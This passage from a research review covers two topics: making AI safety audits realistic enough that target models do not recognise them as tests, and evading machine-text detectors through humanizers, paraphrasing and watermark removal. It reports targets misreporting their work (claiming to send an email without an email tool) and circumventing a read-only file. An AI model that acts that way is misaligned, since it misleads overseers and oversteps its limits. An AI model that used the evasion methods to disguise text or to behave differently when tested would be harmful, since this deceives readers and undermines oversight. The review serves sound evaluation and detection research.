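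The real harness did not make targets express less suspicion. But for most targets, its advantage persisted after the researchers deleted its system prompt, tool definitions and reminders from the transcripts before judging them, so it probably makes the rest of the session more natural too. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, because almost all of its gain came from the deleted text.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the suspicious scenario. They started audits with the first user message from 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the session it copied, up to the user's second message. Neither technique on its own brought the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, and using both did not reliably help. The user's words were the same in both transcripts, so the remaining cues had to be in the simulated environment or in how the target responded to it, and even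 an auditor that imitated a human user perfectly would not have removed them.

This experiment also revealed a weakness in the measure. With Opus 4.7 as target and judge, audits in the real harness beat ordinary audits in 59% of direct comparisons, but did slightly worse than ordinary audits when compared with real sessions (13.6% versus 15.8%). A transcript can have better tool definitions but worse tool results, and which of these matters may depend on what the judge compares it with.

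### Drifting from the test's purpose

The easiest way to make an audit with a suspicious request more realistic is to drop the request. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had judge models score how faithfully each audit carried out its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Critique refinement lowered the score modestly for three targets and more for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73.

To find the cause, they took ten seeds that were prone to drift and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The audits returned to their purpose only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 49% of Opus 4.8's critiques mentioned the seed's specific goal, compared with about 9% of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8 also more often refused to advise on high-stakes scenes, which probably limited the gain in realism but protected the test. GPT-5.5 often wrote complete replacements for the auditor to paste, but forbidding these did not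 reduce the drift, so the problem seems to have been the content of its advice.

The audits drifted despite several safeguards. The critic's prompt included the seed and told the critic not to advise against carrying it out, the auditor received a reminder on every turn, and both were told halfway through the audit to get on with the test. The win rate also rose on seeds where the audit stayed close to its purpose, so removing the test doesn't explain all of the improvement.

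Drift can make a model look safer than it is. In a few of GPT-5.5's refined audits, the target did routine work until the turn limit and never reached the situation that the seed described. Its good behaviour doesn't show how it would have acted in that situation. Testers who use this method should count such audits separately instead of scoring them as passes.

### What the refined audits elicited

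The average score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The refined audits also put the targets in different situations, so the increases don't by themselves show that the first three models had behaved better earlier because they suspected a test. In the refined audits, harmful intentions were less open, the targets faced less pressure, and the conversations took longer to reach the point. The share of audits that ran to the limit of 30 turns rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

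In one seed, the target is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt states this openly and the customer begins with a bare request for MDMA, which Sonnet 4.6 refuses nine times. In the refined audit, the system prompt reads like ordinary shop software, and the customer asks for sellers with good reviews after a bad experience with a scammer. Sonnet 4.6 returns a ranked table of sellers and only objects a turn later, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refuse. Overall, the number of audits in which Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a request that looked legitimate rose from 4 to 19.

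Opus 4.8 more often misreported its own work, for example by saying it had sent an email when it had no email tool. It had less opportunity to do this in the short ordinary audits.

GPT-5.5's score fell largely because its worst behaviour had been a response to crude pressure. In an ordinary audit set at a power station, it finds falsified emissions data, is ordered to stand down, and alerts the regulator anyway. In the refined version, nobody gives it orders and the manager is available, so it raises one authorised alert and refers the matter to management.

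These results do not show how much of the change came from reduced suspicion, because the requests, the pressure and the length also changed. A cleaner experiment would keep the temptation the same and change only incidental cues. Kissane and colleagues came closer to this by keeping the same impossible test and the same ban on changing it, and they found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested, and their audits were still recognisable in most comparisons. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) points out that what an audit elicits can also depend on the material given to the auditor.

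### Longer audits for the same money

A tester could use the extra computing power for more attempts instead. On 50 seeds, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns rather than 30 and let it go back and try different approaches, which produced a median of five to nine branches per audit. By the corrected estimates, this took 1.1 to 1.3 times as much computing power as critique refinement.

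The worst branch of each long audit showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audit of the same seed. This is partly expected when picking the worst of several attempts, and later branches often strayed from the seed. Among branches that stayed close to the seed, the worst ones for Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36, about the same as refined audits (0.35) and higher than ordinary audits (0.23).

Longer audits were much less effective at hiding the test. The researchers used half of the comparisons with real transcripts to choose the most realistic branch and the other half to score it, so that a branch that did well by chance would not inflate the result. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen branches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits of the same seeds. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the chosen branches did no better than ordinary audits, within the margin of error.

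A tester who wants examples of bad behaviour should therefore probably run more attempts. Critique refinement is more useful when an audit finds nothing and the tester wants to know whether to trust that result.

### Starting from a real session

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo avoided inventing most of the scenario by starting from 100 real coding sessions in a public collection. A model chose a natural place to cut each session, and an auditor continued from there for up to three exchanges. In one seed, the target needed to edit a read-only file. In another, a colleague's login details were nearby. In a third, the user only asked questions, to test whether the target would make changes nobody had requested.

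In a sample of 90 audits, the win rate was 0.42, against 0.43 for the real sessions they continued and 0.29 for audits that Petri built from scratch with the same seeds. No target said outright that it was in a test in any of the 900 audits, and a scan for suspicion returned "unsure" five times. The audits could still elicit misbehaviour, since each of the three targets tried to get around the read-only file in 87 to 94 of 100 cases.

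The win rate of 0.42 does not mean that continuation audits are far more realistic than refined ones, because much of the text the judge read was the real beginning of each session. All 90 audits also came from the same ten sessions, and differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, may also be easier to fool than the models that Ahlqvist and colleagues used, since even the audits built from scratch had a win rate of 0.29 with it. A stricter test would show a judge the same real beginning twice, followed once by what the user wrote next and once by the auditor's version.

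Starting audits with real sessions causes other problems. All the sessions came from Claude, but the targets were Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which might detect that they had not written the earlier turns. Lim and Neo did not measure whether this happened. They also found audits in which the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login details, so it never had the chance to use them. Critique refinement could help here too, and would take less compute than in a full audit because the auditor writes only a few exchanges. But the critic would have to make sure that the target still finds the login details.

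## How detector-guided editing makes synthetic text harder to identify

Making a synthetic meeting more realistic may also make it harder to recognise as synthetic. A detector that explains its verdict shows an editor what to change, and the editor can keep revising until the detector no longer flags the text. If other detectors and readers rely on similar cues, they will miss it too. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but on articles, abstracts and social media posts rather than conversations, so the case for dialogue rests partly on analogy.

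### What an explanation gives an editor

The most direct test comes from Russell and colleagues. They had o1-pro write articles meant to escape a detector that followed their guide to the experienced readers' clues. This table gives the share of machine-written articles that each detector caught, with 30 articles per column:

| Detector | Ordinary o1-pro articles | Humanized o1-pro articles |
|---|---|---|
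| Majority of five experienced readers | 96.7% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o with the readers' guide | 80.0% | 3.3% |

GPT-4o failed to detect the humanized articles using the same guide that o1-pro had used to write them. The readers who had supplied the clues still identified every article by majority vote, presumably because they noticed things they had never written down. For example, the humanized articles named a wider variety of people, some of them real, but gave them titles such as "Dr." much more often than journalists do. But the readers were less certain than before, and chose the lowest confidence rating in 15.1% of their judgements.

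This doesn't prove that the explanations were responsible. Russell and colleagues did not test o1-pro humanizing the articles without the guide, and GPT-4o's detection rate also fell when it judged without the guide (from 56.7% to 6.7%). The two columns also cover different articles, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

When a detector outputs only a number, a language model can help explain the result. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the older detector of the same name, trained a classifier to recognise machine-written fake news. A program picks out the five words that most influenced the classifier, and a language model turns them into reasons and suggestions for the next rewrite. In one example, a real report said that nobody yet knew the cause of an explosion, while the fake version blamed a faulty gas line and cited a city inspector.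 The critique objected to the invented cause and the vague source. But these objections may not explain the classifier's result, because the five words included "site" and "blast", which have little to do with either objection, and the language model had also seen the real report.

Hiding a detector's reasons would also hurt people whose writing it flags. Russell and colleagues point out that a teacher who suspects plagiarism may need to show which features of the essay raised the suspicion. Knowing those features would also help a student revise the essay and try again.

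### From one detector to the next

Even if a detector doesn't explain its scores, an editor can exploit it by producing several versions and keeping the one with the lowest synthetic score. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) tested this on an early OpenAI classifier that had caught every machine text at a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier caught about 92% after a single automatic paraphrase, and 80% when the researchers kept the lowest-scoring of ten paraphrases. Pagan and colleagues also made replies harder to detect by choosing among candidates, as described earlier.

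Text that escapes one detector often escapes others. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) tested eight detectors: four neural networks, two that look for watermarks and two that measure how predictable the text is. Paraphrasing guided by one detector lowered the detection rates of all the others. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained models to write in a more human style, and detector performance fell by 5 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of text. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier MAGE caught 99% of machine texts before the models were trained this way and fewer than 20% afterwards.

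The transfer has limits, however. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, included StyleDetect, a detector based on the methods researchers use to recognise an author. It represents each text as a list of numbers that should be similar for two texts by the same author, whatever their topics, and compares new texts with 100 samples of machine writing. The researchers trained three models to write Reddit comments that a chosen detector would rate as human. These are the average AUROCs:

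| Training | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| To fool Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| To fool StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT also fooled Binoculars, which measures something similar, but had almost no effect on StyleDetect. Even training against StyleDetect barely lowered its score. StyleDetect had the advantage of samples from the original models, but a control detector that compared the same samples by meaning scored only 0.64 to 0.67. StyleDetect also still worked well with samples from other models.

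The first two detectors scored 0.35 and 0.34, so they tended to rank the human comments as more synthetic. Someone who knew about the training could reverse the verdicts, but anyone else would mostly suspect the human comments.

Removing one trace can also strengthen another. When Rivera Soto and colleagues used an existing style-imitation tool on machine text, StyleDetect's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.87, but Binoculars' rose from 0.79 to 0.92. They then built a rewriting model that imitates a particular person's style while avoiding detection. On single texts, its output was the hardest to detect of all the methods they compared, including for style-based detectors. Style-based detection can therefore be evaded too, although this takes more deliberate effort.

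These results suggest that editing for realistic conversation would affect some detectors more than others. If an editor gives Priya an objection to the new launch date, the objection is still in the editing model's words, so a detector based on predictability or style might give the meeting about the same score. A reader or model that had relied on her quick agreement would lose its best clue. A loop that removes only discourse cues would then be better at fooling people than at fooling software, but nobody seems to have compared the two on the same conversations.

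### Catching humanized text

The highest evasion rates come from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Its data are 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract in three ways: it polished the abstract, polished it after also reading the article, or wrote a new one from the article alone. A commercial humanizer then rewrote everything. The table shows the share of texts that two commercial detectors gave a score of at least 0.5. Where there are two figures, they are for the earlier and later periods:

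| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished from the abstract alone | 64.4%, 80.1% | 37.6%, 48.5% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4%, 97.3% | 84.3%, 85.1% |
| All three kinds of rewrite, humanized | 1.5%, 3.4% | 4.0%, 3.9% |

At least 96% of the humanized rewrites therefore escaped detection. This figure is hard to interpret because the study counts all three kinds of rewrite as AI text, including polished versions of abstracts that people wrote, and a detector that passes a lightly polished abstract hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But most of the newly written abstracts must have escaped too. They made up a third of the rewrites, so GPTZero would have caught only about 12% of them even if every rewrite it still flagged had been newly written.

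A slightly lower threshold would not have helped much, because Pangram's average score for humanized texts from the later period was only 0.03 to 0.04. GPT-5 Nano, which the study also tried as a detector, still flagged 70% to 80% of the humanized rewrites, but it also flagged 47% of the abstracts from 2013–15, which no chatbot could have written. The study tested only one humanizer and did not check whether its rewrites kept the original meaning. Wang and colleagues found that humanizers often change facts.

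So an author who only asked a model to lightly polish their text was far more likely to be flagged than one who also used the humanizer. The study concludes that detector scores alone should not count as evidence of misconduct.

Developers can respond by training detectors on humanized text. *DAMAGE* (2025), from the makers of Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and trained a detector on rewritten text. The detector recognised the output of humanizers it had not seen in training and remained effective against a model trained specifically to fool it. Pangram also caught 90% of the humanized articles in Russell and colleagues' test, but a newer version missed nearly all the humanized abstracts in 2026. These results don't contradict each other, because the abstracts were shorter than most articles and came from a different humanizer. They do suggest that retraining protects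 against known methods better than against new ones.

Ma and colleagues retrain their classifier in each of five rounds. The generator uses the critiques to write 500 fake articles, and the classifier then trains on these fakes and 500 new real articles. The classifier generally improved from round to round, and it did better than other detectors on fakes from a generator that was not used in its training. Critiques meant to improve the fakes thus also improved the classifier, which is possible only if the people who run the classifier have access to the fakes.

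Another approach is to measure features that humanizers change less. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triospect* that humanizers mostly change a text's wording and leave its ideas in place. In their method, a language model writes two new versions of each text, one with simpler wording but the same ideas and one with the same style but different ideas. An existing detector scores the original and both versions, and a statistical model combines the three scores.

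On a new collection of essays, news, stories and scientific introductions, humanizing lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.913 to 0.627 and that of Triospect from 0.960 to 0.850. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Triospect raised the share of humanized texts caught from 31% to 44%, so more than half still went undetected. Texts humanized with commercial tools were the hardest to detect, while Fast-DetectGPT had little difficulty with texts that people had edited by hand.

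Triospect might work less well on edited dialogue because its most useful extra signal is the content, and it relies on the editor leaving that alone. An editor who adds an objection, drops a topic and lets the ending trail off changes the content on purpose.

### The theoretical limit

Every detector depends on a difference between human and machine text. The total variation distance (TV) measures that difference as the largest gap any yes-or-no test can achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. If the best possible test flags 55% of machine texts and 45% of human ones, TV is 0.1. TV ranges from 0, when the two kinds of text have the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap.

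It follows that a detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Adding up the best possible true-positive rates over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.1, this is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. The limit is stricter for users who can tolerate few false accusations:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
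|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The formula is a theorem, but it doesn't give the size of TV for any real model. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people. They support this with experiments on small artificial languages and on GPT-2 models of different sizes, in which larger models came closer to the text they imitated. The assumption may not hold for modern assistants, since Naous and colleagues found that the better ones were worse at simulating users. Detector-guided editing is a more direct way to reduce TV.

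Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but argue that a detector can use more than one text. Someone who suspects a social media account is a bot, for example, can read hundreds of its posts. If the TV for one post is above zero, the TV for a set of independent posts approaches 1 as the set grows, which raises the limit on AUROC.

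A test that flags 55% of machine texts and 45% of human ones is nearly useless on a single post. But if an investigator counts the flags on 25 posts from each account, the AUROC is about 0.76, and with 100 posts it is about 0.92. The number of posts needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of machine and human text, so an editor who halves that distance forces the investigator to collect four times as many posts.

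Rivera Soto and colleagues found that averaging detector scores over several texts from the same source made evasive models easier to detect, though the number of texts needed varied. Reddit comments by a model trained to fool Fast-DetectGPT became easy to detect with five comments, while those from the team's own rewriting model remained hard to detect until there were about 50. On blogs, which were unlike its training data, the rewriting model also became detectable with five texts. They argue that teachers, conference organisers and online platforms often already have several texts by the same person and should judge them together.

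More samples don't help a teacher who has only one essay by a new student, or a reader who sees only one forum thread. They help less when a person writes some of an account's posts and a model writes the rest, and they don't clear a person who always writes like a model.

A synthetic corpus is easier to identify, because anyone with the whole set can look for regularities such as those OSynth's checklist may create. The problem arises when somebody copies one meeting out of the corpus and presents it as real.

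### Manufactured agreement and feigned hesitation

Chakraborty and colleagues list fake news, plagiarism and deceptive product reviews among the likely misuses of machine text. Bouleimen and colleagues warn that people could also use undetected machine discussions to create an artificial consensus or to increase polarisation through coordinated "AI swarms".

Removing the cues of easy agreement could make such a campaign more convincing. Readers may well become suspicious if twelve accounts on a town's forum all praise a building project within an hour. But the thread looks like a real debate if three of them complain about parking, two quarrel and most eventually support the project. Bouleimen and colleagues measured only whether people could tell the discussions apart, not whether the discussions changed anyone's mind.

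A different objection concerns assistants that imitate human speech when they talk to people. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design code for chatbots, based on earlier research and consultations with psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. The code rules out artificial hesitations and very casual speech when they are used to make a chatbot seem human rather than to help it communicate. It also requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person. The concern is that human-like signals change what users expect from a chatbot and how much they trust it, and may lead them to become attached to it.

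The researchers tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, most of them rewritten from real chats. Failure to disclose was among the most common violations, occurring in 63% of the relevant checks across all models. Even Grok-4.7, which had the fewest violations overall, failed 53.1% of these checks. The rates don't apply to everyday chats, because the researchers selected messages that had led at least one of three older models to break the code.

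The code allows an informed adult to ask for role-play, and it doesn't cover written corpora. An "um" in a meeting labelled as synthetic deceives nobody, but a voice assistant trained on such meetings may learn to hesitate with people who don't know they are talking to a machine. Corpus builders could reduce this risk by keeping a version without the added hesitations.

### Identification that does not depend on style

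Making machine text more realistic makes it harder to identify only as long as people identify it by its style. With a label, a watermark or a stored copy, they can identify even a transcript that reads exactly like a real one.

Labels are the simplest option. The publisher of a synthetic corpus can state the origin in every file as well as in the description of the collection, so that a file separated from the collection still carries the label. But anyone can delete the label, and a licence that forbids passing the text off as human will mostly restrain people who wouldn't have done so anyway.

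Watermarks are harder to delete because they are in the choice of words. In a common scheme, the model slightly favours words from a secret list that changes with each word, and a program with access to the lists checks whether a text contains more of the listed words than expected by chance. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes this as deliberately increasing the distance between human and machine text, which raises the theoretical limit on detection accuracy.

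However, rewriting weakens watermarks. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests of an early scheme on passages of about 300 tokens, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 80.7% or 54.6% after one paraphrase, depending on the paraphrasing model. After five paraphrases, it was below 20%. Shorter passages were even easier to disguise, which is a problem for chat messages. The researchers also used a model's output to learn enough about the secret lists to write text that falsely appeared to carry the watermark, so a watermark can't prove where a text came from.

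A detector-revision loop rewrites the text repeatedly, which may unintentionally erase the drafting model's watermark. Whether the final text is watermarked then depends on whether the last model to rewrite it adds its own watermark.

Companies can also store what their models write and search the records for close matches. In the same experiments, this method caught almost all machine texts after one paraphrase but fewer than about 60% after five. Storing users' conversations threatens their privacy. The method can also flag human writing, because if somebody has a model paraphrase a student's own essay, the paraphrase enters the records and the original then matches it. A publisher of synthetic meetings can keep a searchable archive without the privacy problem because the conversations are invented.

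For individual authors, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's account of the work. These are much better evidence than a detector's score, but they take time to check.

### The EU's marking duties

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came on the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, when iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that the duty had taken effect. According to the law firm Cobalt, text already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. The Commission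 has also published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

Developers have begun to comply. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

People and organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose its origin. Text that a human has reviewed before publication is exempt, according to Usercentrics, which sells privacy software. The duty might cover a fake debate about a building project, but the people behind it are unlikely to disclose that it is AI-generated.

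The marks may also do little for ordinary readers. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that readers learn nothing from a mark unless they have access to a program that can read it. The duty to mark content is also too recent for anyone to know how well marks survive rewriting in practice, or how many will be missing because people ran open models on their own computers with marking switched off.

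### Publishing or holding back

Researchers have good reasons to publish methods for making synthetic text realistic. Safety evaluators need convincing tests, and EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark that treats seeming human as a fault in chatbots, relied on such a method. A model compared each rewritten message with three others and discarded the rewrite if it seemed the least human of the four. Seven people later tried to pick the real message from pairs, and they were right only 29% of the time when the pair included a rewrite that had passed.

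Publication also helps the developers of detectors. Russell and colleagues call for more public research on humanizing because it would provide better training data, and Rivera Soto and colleagues say that studying attacks reveals the weaknesses of current defences. Secrecy would do little to stop students, who can already buy humanizers. A description of how real meetings differ from synthetic ones is also useful to many people with no wish to deceive.

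The case for restraint is stronger when releasing finished tools than when publishing findings. A forger who learns that models agree too readily must still work out how to edit the text, while a trained rewriting model edits it for them. Rivera Soto and colleagues released their models along with their results. Their method takes about 5.6 seconds per text, ten times as long as generating text with a model trained to fool one detector, and they suggest that this slowness would discourage large-scale use. That seems optimistic, since one graphics processor could still rewrite about 15,000 texts a day.

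Unlimited access to a detector's exact scores carries a similar risk, because an editor can use them to choose among drafts. Operators could limit checks per user or report only broad categories, but still give detailed reasons to people who have to answer an accusation.

For conversation corpora, a reasonable compromise is to publish the measurements, the cue detector's prompts and the labelled text, including the unrevised drafts. Developers could then train detectors on both the drafts and the revisions. Builders who only want realistic meetings don't need a model trained specifically to defeat provenance detectors, so the developers of such a model could share it only with researchers who work on detection.
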